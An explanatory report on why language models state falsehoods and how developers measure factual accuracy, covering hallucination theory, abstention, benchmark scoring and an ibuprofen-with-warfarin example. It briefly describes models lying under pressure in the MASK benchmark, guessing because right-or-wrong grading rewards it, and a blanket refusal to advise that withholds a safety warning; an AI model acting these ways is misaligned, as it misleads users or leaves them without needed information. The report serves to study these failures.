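# Training and Testing Language Models for Factual Accuracy

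## What it means for a language model to be factually accurate

A language model is factually accurate to the extent that the statements in its answers are true. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and then picking one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and many people now ask them questions they once asked a search engine or a pharmacist.

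False replies tend to read like true ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and the third "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied "I don't know" or asked where the letters came from. A plausible false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Some computer scientists dislike the word because it likens a program to a person seeing things that aren't there, but it remains in common use.

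### How developers train a model, and where truth could enter

Developers build a model in two phases. The first, pretraining, adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a huge corpus of text. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, has published every stage of one such project. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by another 100 billion chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general-knowledge question answering.

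Sentences in this phase are not labelled true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the model is trained only on examples of fluent language, so a right date of birth and a wrong one are two strings of text, one perhaps more common than the other. The Olmo developers favoured higher-quality documents, but these can still contain wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues show that, for statistical reasons, next-word prediction produces false statements even when the training text contains no errors.

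*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that pretraining produces a base model, which treats an instruction as text to continue. When asked for the capital of Australia, it may continue with three more quiz questions. Post-training, the second phase, turns it into a model that answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to example instructions. In preference tuning, people compare answers and pick the better one. Developers then either train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices and score answers, or adjust the language model directly from the comparisons. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more probable. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning overlap, since a reward model can supply the reward.

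None of this involves looking anything up. The example answers are true if their writers checked them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes preference tuning as pushing the model towards whatever a judge scores higher, where the judge is a person or a small model of human taste. A judge who doesn't know how far apart ibuprofen doses should be cannot reliably favour the answer with the right interval.

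A correctness check is easiest to build into training at the reinforcement learning stage. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for which every prompt at this stage came with a programmatic test of correctness, so its developers needed no reward model. This approach suits mathematics and code because a program can compare a final number or run the code. It also works fairly well for short factual questions with stored answers, but not for a page of medical advice.

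A language model can improve at tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, without becoming more accurate about facts. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model scores 96.2, while its predecessor of the same size scores 49.2. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the newer model scores 30.9 and its predecessor 37.2. The two models also differ in their pretraining, so these figures do not establish that reinforcement learning caused the drop.

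Reinforcement learning reshapes attempts that the model already makes, as *What Broke & Why* stresses, so it cannot reinforce an answer the model never gives. If none of a model's attempts includes the right year, rewards can only change which of its other answers it gives, and those usually include "I don't know."

### Correct, wrong or withheld

When a question has a single right answer, a model can give that answer, give a wrong one, or decline to answer. Declining is called abstention, and coverage is the share of questions the model answers. OpenAI published how often each outcome occurred for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns are calculated from the first three.

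| Model | Correct | Wrong | Withheld | Coverage | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 48% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | 24% |

Accuracy usually means the share of all questions that a model gets right. By that measure, o4-mini scores two points higher than the other model, but it also makes nearly three times as many errors. Someone who intends to act on the answers would presumably prefer the model with fewer errors. OpenAI likewise ranks a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last in its guidelines for its models.

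OpenAI treats the error rate on this test as the hallucination rate, which seems reasonable for questions this short. But *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that exact-match grading can mark a valid answer wrong because its wording isn't on the list of accepted answers. Even an answer that really is wrong may be a common human misconception that the model has reproduced rather than a random guess.

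### When the answer is long

A longer answer can be partly right, and it can also leave out facts it should include. To grade one, a tester splits it into atomic claims, short statements that a person or program can check separately. Factual precision is the share of those claims that are correct, though many tests check only whether the evidence found supports them. Factual recall, or completeness, is the share of the facts needed for a complete answer that the answer includes.

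Suppose someone writes: "I take warfarin. How should I take 200mg ibuprofen tablets for a headache?" Warfarin is a medicine that helps to prevent blood clots. For the dose, the NHS's *how and when to take ibuprofen* gives four facts:

- one or two tablets at a time
- up to three times a day
- at least four hours between doses
- no more than six tablets in 24 hours

Fifth, and more important than the first four facts, ibuprofen may increase the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin, according to *ANT006 Warfarin*, a patient leaflet from Royal United Hospitals Bath. The NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* therefore tells people on warfarin to speak to their doctor before they start ibuprofen. SDCEP's *bleeding tendencies*, guidance for Scottish dentists, explains that drugs of ibuprofen's type can irritate the gut and make platelets clump less, which can worsen any bleed. Sixth, paracetamol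 is an alternative that is safe with warfarin at the lowest dose that controls the pain, according to the NHS's *taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*.

Now take three possible answers and score them against those six facts.

| Answer | Factual precision | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| A covers all six points but puts two hours between doses | 5 of 6 (83%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
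| B gives the four dosing facts correctly and stops | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| C reads "I can't advise on medicines" | undefined, as there are no claims | 0 of 6 |

Answer B has the highest precision, but it is probably also the most dangerous of the three, since it gives a dosing schedule to a person who should not start the drug without asking. Its recall is lower because it omits the warning, but a plain count gives that omission no more weight than the missing tip about paracetamol. Answer C contains nothing false, and how much harm it does depends on where the person looks for advice next. A better way to decline would be "I don't know whether that is safe with warfarin, so ask a pharmacist before you take any", which withholds the dose but still conveys the most important point.

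Medical tests suggest that B is the common kind of failure. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had specialists rate the benefit and harm of 4,249 possible actions across 100 real cases in which a physician had asked a specialist for written advice. They then graded the recommendations of 20 language models and four clinical AI tools. Depending on the model, potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and recall was worse than precision for nearly every model. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing. It risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models, which gives some idea of how harmful answer C can be.

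*IatroBench* (2026), another clinical test, had similar results. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for harm from omission and 0.09 for harm from what its answers contained, while Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.28 and 0.60. These results deserve less weight than those of Wu and colleagues because Opus scored the answers and was also one of the six models tested, with the lowest omission harm, and because GPT-5.2's result was not statistically significant in the registered analysis (p = 0.08). *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* reports a milder version of the pattern, with answers to cancer patients' questions that were accurate overall but only moderately complete.

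### Honesty, faithfulness and calibration

People often use "accurate" for three other properties, and a method that improves one of them can leave accuracy where it was.

A model is honest when its statements match its beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses one prompt to elicit a proxy for the model's belief and another to pressure the model to state something else. A statement that contradicts the elicited belief counts as a lie. For example, a model might say that ibuprofen can be taken every four hours when a user asks plainly, but every two hours when its instructions are to promote a painkiller. Its belief is accurate, but its second statement is dishonest. A model that learned an outdated dose in pretraining and repeats it in every setting is honest but wrong. In the MASK results, larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

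Most hallucinations probably fit neither case. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that when a widely used model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is more likely to be making something up than to have learned a false belief. This is hard to confirm because researchers have to infer the model's beliefs from its outputs. If the hypothesis is right, training a model to state its beliefs will do little about PGGB, where the model had no belief to state.

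Faithfulness is agreement with a document that the user or developer has supplied. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) counts any departure from the source as a faithfulness error, even if it is true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the supplied text wrongly dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998. The model's answer is correct but unfaithful, since a faithful answer would have repeated the wrong date.

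The same terms are used for both properties, which causes confusion. Many papers call an unfaithful statement an "intrinsic" hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary that says the American drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine, when the source article says the regulator approved it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that some researchers go further and would use "hallucination" only for mismatches with the evidence the model was supposed to use, and "factuality" for truth about the world. Two tests that each report a "hallucination rate" may therefore be counting different kinds of error.

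A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A well-calibrated model can still be wrong nearly every time. If it guesses 10 September as the birthday of each of thousands of strangers, and gives each guess a 1 in 365 chance of being right, its confidence will match its accuracy almost perfectly. A model that gets 90% of its answers right but states 60% confidence in each is accurate but badly calibrated. OpenAI argues that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. A small model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with a little Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Kalai and colleagues use the term slightly differently, to describe the probabilities a model computes for pieces of text. Pretrained models tend to be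 well calibrated in that sense but still state falsehoods.

### What someone improving a model has to decide

The first decision is which errors matter, which depends on how the model is used. Kalai and colleagues observe that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. In the warfarin case, the missing warning is a more serious error than the wrong interval. Wu and colleagues account for such differences by giving severe errors more weight than mild ones in their scores.

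This report covers measurement next, before training, because developers use test scores to choose data, methods and finished models. A test that marks "I don't know" as a failure favours models that guess, and a test that checks only the claims an answer makes will favour answer B.

Training can lower a model's error rate by teaching it to get more facts right, to state its doubt when doubt is warranted, or to decline to answer more often. These goals need different training data and different rewards, and the last can make the model less useful.

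Finally, a developer can supply sources through retrieval, in which the system fetches documents for the model to use as it answers. The four clinical tools that Wu and colleagues tested all use retrieval, and as a group they had the lowest rates of severe error. Retrieval may not be the only reason, because these are specialised products that may differ from general chatbots in other ways. Prompts that encouraged complete recommendations improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse.

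## Why training produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid answers with recognising them to explain why even error-free training text leads to false statements. They first made this argument in a preprint that OpenAI released in September 2025. Their main theorem shows that if a pretrained model's probabilities poorly separate true statements from false ones, the model will also write false ones.

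### From recognising errors to making them

In the recognition task, called "Is it valid?", a classifier labels each text as valid or invalid. The texts are all plausible and of one kind, such as statements of people's birthdays. Half of them come from the training text, which Kalai and colleagues assume to be free of errors, and the other half are picked at random from the plausible errors.

Developers don't train language models on this task, but any language model can serve as the classifier because it assigns a probability to every text. The classifier labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. This threshold is the probability each error would have if the model produced only errors, all equally often.

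The theorem then sets a minimum for the model's error rate:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own output that is erroneous.
- err_iiv is the share of test examples that the model labels wrongly when it serves as the classifier.
- |V| is the number of valid texts, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ (delta) is the gap between how often the model produces texts above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the training data. It is a weak measure of calibration.

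The proof handles the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. Each error that the classifier accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The classifier can also reject valid texts because the model gives them low probabilities. If these texts make up 30% of the training data, about 30% of a calibrated model's output must also be low-probability texts. Valid texts can make up only a little of that 30%, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

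Suppose the model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. The right date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects it along with the wrong ones. This mislabels the valid half of the test, which makes err_iiv 1/2. With one valid date and δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%. If the model instead put nearly all its probability on the right date, the classifier would make no mistakes and the formula would give a negative minimum, which places no constraint on the error rate.

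The argument requires δ to be small. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives the training text low probabilities. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which this loss changes when one scales all the above-threshold probabilities by the same factor. If δ were far from zero, rescaling them would lower the loss, so ordinary training should make δ small. The requirement is modest, since a model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a δ of zero without having learned anything. The theorem doesn't depend on the model's architecture or on its writing one word at a time.

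### Facts that appear only once

The minimum error rate depends on the kind of statement. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, and OpenAI observes that spelling errors disappear as models grow. But a model can't work out a person's birthday from patterns. When OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

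Kalai and colleagues model such cases as arbitrary facts, where each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of every other answer. If the training data never give a person's birthday, the proof treats the date as if it were drawn after training had finished. No training method can then do better than chance at guessing that birthday. The remaining step is to estimate how often the model will be asked a question whose answer was not in its training data.

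Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this from the training data. Suppose ten training sentences state birthdays. Six give Einstein's, two give Marie Curie's, and the last two come from local obituaries of two people mentioned nowhere else. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples, here 2/10 or 20%. Each obituary sentence would be new to someone who had read only the other nine. It is therefore reasonable to expect about 20% of further sentences from the same source to concern someone new.

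Singletons, the facts that appear once in the training data, matter because they indicate how many facts are missing from the data. A model doesn't necessarily get the singletons themselves wrong, since it could memorise both obituaries.

For birthdays, the minimum error rate is:

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm. The 2 is the number of valid responses (the right date and "I don't know"), and 364 is the number of wrong dates. The third term allows for an unlucky sample, in which the singletons give a poor estimate of the share of unseen facts or the model's guesses happen to be right unusually often. With that allowance, the formula holds with at least 99% probability.

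The table gives the result for a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero. The last column comes from a companion theorem, which shows that some calibrated model does at least this well.

| Training examples (N) | Third term | Minimum error rate for any calibrated model | Error rate that some calibrated model stays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | none (the formula is negative) | 24.1% |
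| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% | 20.0% |

According to OpenAI's own summary, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them appear once in the training data. This is about right for very large datasets, but the theorem guarantees a minimum of only 7.7% at a million examples and no minimum below roughly 330,000. The true minimum at a million examples is probably much closer to 20%, because several steps in the proof use loose bounds.

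The calibrated model behind the last column memorises every answer it has seen. For people whose dates it hasn't seen, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random. This helps to explain why adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough to prevent false statements. A model that imitates the text learns to abstain as often as its writers did, but its gaps in knowledge are different from theirs.

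It is hard to know how many real facts are singletons. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which presents an earlier version of the theory without prompts or abstention, uses the example of posts about who ate what for lunch. If half of these facts appear only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it describes. More text may not help much, because in many kinds of data the share of items that appear only once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. Country capitals, by contrast, appear so often that their singleton rate is about zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

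Invented references to books and articles, which have been a prominent kind of hallucination, fit the theory less well. Authors list their work on web pages and CVs, and indexes list it again, so few references should be singletons. Kalai and Vempala therefore saw no statistical reason for models to invent them. Kalai and colleagues reply that invented references don't contradict their theorem, which sets only a minimum, and that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. That seems plausible, but it means the singleton rate doesn't explain these hallucinations.

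The theorem also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training data contain. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when these assumptions fail. Other departures from the theorem's assumptions could reduce errors. For instance, a person's nationality is partly predictable from their name, so a model that has never read about them can guess it better than chance. The theory also counts an answer as a single error whether it contains one falsehood or ten, which makes it a poor guide to long answers.

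### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts repeat. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records that listed an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, then used it to generate 10,000 new records. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

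The error rate rose more slowly than it should have for a perfectly calibrated model. But calibration also worsened as the singleton rate rose, and the theory's minimum error rate falls by the amount of miscalibration, so the slower rise is consistent with the theory. Miao and Kearns found that the strength of the relationship varied considerably with the model and the data. The singleton rate is therefore more useful for predicting whether errors will increase or decrease than for predicting an error rate.

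Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies, and again the models hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once. Deliberately damaging a model's calibration could also reduce its errors. In one run with T5-Small, where about 28% of facts appeared once, they trained the model normally until the final stage, when they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving slowly under normal training. Repetition seems to make the model favour statements it has learned well over uncertain ones.

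The result for the GPT-2 models is weaker but probably more relevant, since their design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repetition at the start of training cut hallucinations by 8% to 10%, while repetition at the end made hallucinations worse. It would be premature to start duplicating training data on this evidence, especially as developers remove duplicates partly to stop models from memorising text instead of learning general rules.

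Kalai and colleagues cite these experiments as largely corroborating their theory. The experiments do support the direction of the effect, but the models are small and old, the facts are artificial, and fine-tuning on 10,000 biographies is very different from pretraining on trillions of tokens. The two reviewers listed on the published paper have the same initials and affiliations as Kalai and Vempala, who proved the original theorem, so the review was perhaps less independent than one would like.

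### Errors with other causes

Language models sometimes get questions wrong even when the answers follow a clear rule. OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and two other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The model receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters hard to count even though no fact is missing. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spells the word letter by letter and gets the count right.

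Kalai and colleagues call this a poor-model error, and the theorem covers it too. If a model is a bad classifier even with the best possible setting of its internal numbers, it must also be bad at generating text. Their example is the trigram model, a design from the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. It must be wrong at least half the time across this sentence and its counterpart beginning with "He", however much text it is trained on. More examples of the same kind would do little. The remedy is a better model, or a better procedure such as spelling the word out.

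Real training text also contains errors, which the theorem leaves out for simplicity. Models reproduce some of them, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, although post-training reduces these. Developers can correct false statements in the training data, but that doesn't prevent errors about facts missing from the data, such as a person's birthday.

A further cause is a mismatch between the training text and the questions people ask. OpenAI suggests that some models may err when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because the question is rare in their training data. Kalai and Vempala give a more extreme case, a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". No such elves exist, so any names would be invented, but writers rarely start such a sentence and then admit they have no idea.

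Finally, some questions, such as what a well-encrypted message contains, have definite answers that no feasible computation can find, so a model should decline to answer them.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim to prove that nobody can eliminate hallucination from language models. They define a hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and the output of a computable function that gives the one correct answer to every question.

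The proof is a diagonal argument, a technique that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. If the models and questions are numbered, the correct answer to question 1 can be defined as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. If the correct answer to question n must instead differ from the answers of models 1 through n, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

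The proof is valid, but Xu and colleagues constructed the set of correct answers specifically to make the models fail. They do not show that drug doses or dates of birth form such a set. They also give more natural examples, such as listing every string of a given length made from two characters. The number of strings doubles with each added character, so the list soon becomes too long for current models to write, but few users will ask for it.

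A model can also be wrong on infinitely many questions without this mattering much. If it erred only on questions more than a million words long, hardly anyone would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a somewhat stronger theorem than Xu and colleagues do, showing that there is a single set of correct answers on which every model errs infinitely often. The paper still maintains that this result "is not a practical issue".

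Kalai and Vempala's theorem applies only to calibrated models, and they write that it should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's preprint supports this with a counterexample, a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. The program answers questions it can look up or calculate, such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. As long as the database is correct, it never makes an error.

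A model that answers every birthday question with "I don't know" avoids the theorem's minimum error rate because its δ is large. The training text always gives a date, so all of the model's output is above the threshold and none of the training text is. This makes δ equal to 1, and the minimum error rate falls below zero. A model can therefore avoid errors on unknown facts if its developers give up the close imitation of text that pretraining aims for. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, though this makes it somewhat less calibrated, and tests that give no credit for abstention favor guessing.

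Xu and colleagues accept much of this. They note that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem doesn't apply to models that draw on outside knowledge such as a database. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the model may decline to answer. A model that must answer every question a computer could in principle answer will sometimes be wrong, but one that may decline can avoid errors. OpenAI's reply is more useful because a model that may decline is closer to what most users need. But its example is a program that almost nobody would want as a chatbot, and it doesn't show how low the error rate can go for a model that answers a wide range of questions.

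### The trade-off between validity and breadth

A separate branch of theory concerns whether a program can avoid errors without restricting itself to a narrow range of outputs. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies a game in which an opponent chooses a language, meaning any set of valid strings, from a known list of candidates. The opponent reveals valid strings one at a time, and the player must eventually produce only strings that are valid and new.

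Earlier work showed that identifying the opponent's language is impossible for many lists. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that producing valid strings is always possible, provided the candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. According to *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), their algorithm keeps a sequence of candidates that are consistent with the strings so far, each containing the next. It then generates from the smallest one it has considered. Eventually the true language is in this sequence, and any string from a candidate contained in it is valid.

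The algorithm gives up variety to keep its output valid. Suppose the strings so far are 16, 32 and 48, and the candidate languages are the multiples of 2, 4, 8 and 16. The algorithm generates multiples of 16. If the true language is the even numbers, every output is valid, but 2, 6 and 10 never appear. A few more samples would correct the problem in this small example, but with richer lists of candidates, the algorithm may go on leaving out much of the language.

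Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether every successful algorithm must have this limitation, a question that Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) also take up in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, found that it must for many kinds of language. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) credits them with settling the question for a large family of language models. A model in that family that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid strings or suffer mode collapse, which means that it produces only a limited range of outputs.

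*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) proves that a program allowed to keep making errors indefinitely can handle collections of languages that it otherwise could not, even if the errors become so rare that their long-run rate is zero. Allowing higher error rates lets it handle still more collections. The proofs concern very large collections of languages.

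It is less clear how far this applies to a system that answers questions. Breadth in these theorems means being able to produce every valid string, but a system that advises on ibuprofen doesn't need to produce every true sentence about it, only to answer the questions people ask and decline those it can't answer. Declining lowers coverage, which is a real drawback, but the theorems don't indicate how large the loss would be. They describe what happens eventually, given an unlimited supply of examples, and most give no error rate for a model that has seen a finite amount of text.

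## Scoring short answers

A short-answer test is the simplest way to measure factual accuracy. Each question has one correct answer, which the tester writes down in advance, and a person or program compares the model's answer with it. The hard parts are finding questions that have only one correct answer and deciding how much to penalize a wrong answer.

### Building the test

If a pharmacy chain wants to test a model's knowledge of medicines, "How much ibuprofen can I take?" is a poor question because the answer depends on the person's age, the strength of the tablets and any advice from a doctor. "According to the NHS, how many 200mg ibuprofen tablets can an adult take in 24 hours without medical advice?" is better because it has one answer, six. The tester should store that answer with its source and date, since the NHS may change its guidance.

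Some ambiguities are harder to spot. OpenAI's preprint gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Nothing in the question or the answer reveals the mistake, so a grader can't score the answer reliably. One way to find such questions is to have a second person answer each one without seeing the stored answer. Test writers can then rewrite or drop the questions on which the two people disagree.

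The choice of questions also affects the score. For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, used a language model to write the original 6,000 questions. The questions cover 42 topics and draw on academic and industry sources. Using a model makes a large test affordable, but the questions still need checking. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company later corrected questions that were ambiguous or contained errors, and dropped those that had become too easy to distinguish between models. Dropping the easy questions lowered most scores, so a model that gets 60% on such a test may do much better on the questions people ordinarily ask.

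The more questions a test has, the smaller the difference it can detect. For a model that gets about half the questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points with 200 questions and about 2 with 3,000.

Artificial Analysis grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. In the ibuprofen example, "six" and "1,200mg in total" are correct, "eight" is incorrect, and "ask a pharmacist" is not attempted. A tester might call "fewer than ten" partial, since it is true but too vague to use.

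Unlike exact matching, a model judge can recognise that "1,200mg" and "six tablets" mean the same thing. Artificial Analysis uses GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, as its judge. But OpenAI warns that model judges sometimes accept wrong answers, and this mistake favours models that guess. If a judge accepted 4% of wrong answers on SimpleQA, o4-mini's accuracy would rise by three percentage points and gpt-5-thinking-mini's by only one, because o4-mini gives far more wrong answers. It is therefore worth having people regrade a random sample.

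A model may also have seen the questions in training and could have memorised the correct answers. The usual safeguard is to keep most of the questions private and publish a sample. If a model does noticeably better on the published questions than on the private ones, a likely cause is that the published ones leaked into its training data.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports this comparison for 86 models. Scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991, and public scores averaged 0.2 points lower. The company ran the comparison when it launched the new version, before models had much chance to train on the newly published questions, so the result mainly shows that the two sets are about equally hard. Repeating the comparison with later models would be a better test for leaks. Each model should be checked separately, because an average over 86 models could hide one that had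 trained on the public set. Private questions can leak too, because testing a proprietary model usually means sending them to its developer's servers.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Many tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.1 points on average and abstaining scores zero, and guessing still has the higher average if the chance is only 1%. OpenAI's preprint proves that under this scoring, abstaining never gives the highest expected score, whatever the model believes about which answers are correct.

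Counting only correct answers can substantially change how models rank. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets four of the 40 right and scores 64, despite making 36 false statements. Guessing is even easier on multiple-choice tests. A model that guessed blindly on MMLU-Pro, a widely used test with about 12,000 questions and ten options for each, would get about 1,200 right.

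Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks for the preprint, and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining:

- GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR use multiple-choice questions.
- Omni-MATH and the hardest part of MATH test mathematics.
- BBH and Humanity's Last Exam mix multiple-choice questions with short written answers.
- IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions, and SWE-bench checks whether its software repairs pass a set of tests.

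The exception was WildBench, in which a model judge grades each answer from 1 to 10. Even there, the grading guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

Several of these benchmarks don't test factual knowledge, and a failed software repair is a different sort of error from a false date of birth. But a developer who picks whichever version of a model scores highest on these tests will tend to pick one that guesses. OpenAI says in its post on the paper that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The argument is about incentives, and the preprint doesn't measure how much of the problem they account for. The incentive to guess remains when a model can search the web, because guessing still raises its expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

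### A penalty that sets a confidence threshold

The alternative is to take points away for wrong answers. Let t be the confidence threshold, the probability of being right above which answering should be worthwhile. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

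Answering is better than abstaining when the expected score, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) and rearranging gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Expanding both sides and cancelling −pt leaves p > t.

At a threshold of 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model is 80% likely to be right, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. (The preprint gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, which appears to be a mistake, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 have penalties of 1 and 9, and a threshold of zero has no penalty, which is ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

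OpenAI's SimpleQA results for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, given earlier, show how much this matters. The table gives the two models' scores per 100 questions.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 24 − 75 = −51 | 22 − 26 = −4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 24 − 225 = −201 | 22 − 78 = −56 |

The two models tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is 2/49 of a point, which corresponds to a threshold of about 4%. Below that, o4-mini scores higher, so it is the better choice only for someone who would want an answer with a 1 in 25 chance of being right.

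Both models score below zero at 0.5 and 0.75, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would beat them. This comparison is a little unfair because the penalties were applied after the models had answered. The models might have abstained more often if they had been given the rule.

OpenAI therefore proposes stating the confidence threshold in the instructions for each question. For example, a model could be told to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points and "I don't know" loses none. Human exams such as India's JEE, NEET and GATE have similarly deducted marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT did in earlier years. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains does well when the penalty is high, and one that often guesses does well when it is low. Stating the penalty lets a single model adapt and do well in both cases.

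Stated thresholds also let a tester check whether a model adapts to them, by asking it the same questions at thresholds of, say, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. As the threshold rises, the model should answer fewer questions, and the share of its answers that are correct should stay above the threshold. OpenAI calls this behavioural calibration. A model could pass this test by answering only the easiest few questions, so the tester also needs to look at coverage, the share of questions the model answers.

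Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical for a general benchmark to match its penalty to real-world harm, which varies with the question and the user. Someone testing a model for one purpose can at least try. If the pharmacy chain judges that a wrong dose does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold should be 0.95. Abstaining may also do harm, for instance if a customer has to wait for a pharmacist. If a right answer has value R, a wrong one W and abstaining A, the threshold becomes (A − W)/(R − W). The more harm abstaining does, the lower A is, and the lower the threshold. Developers can also use these scores as rewards in training, which has its own difficulties that a later section covers.

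### Error rate against coverage

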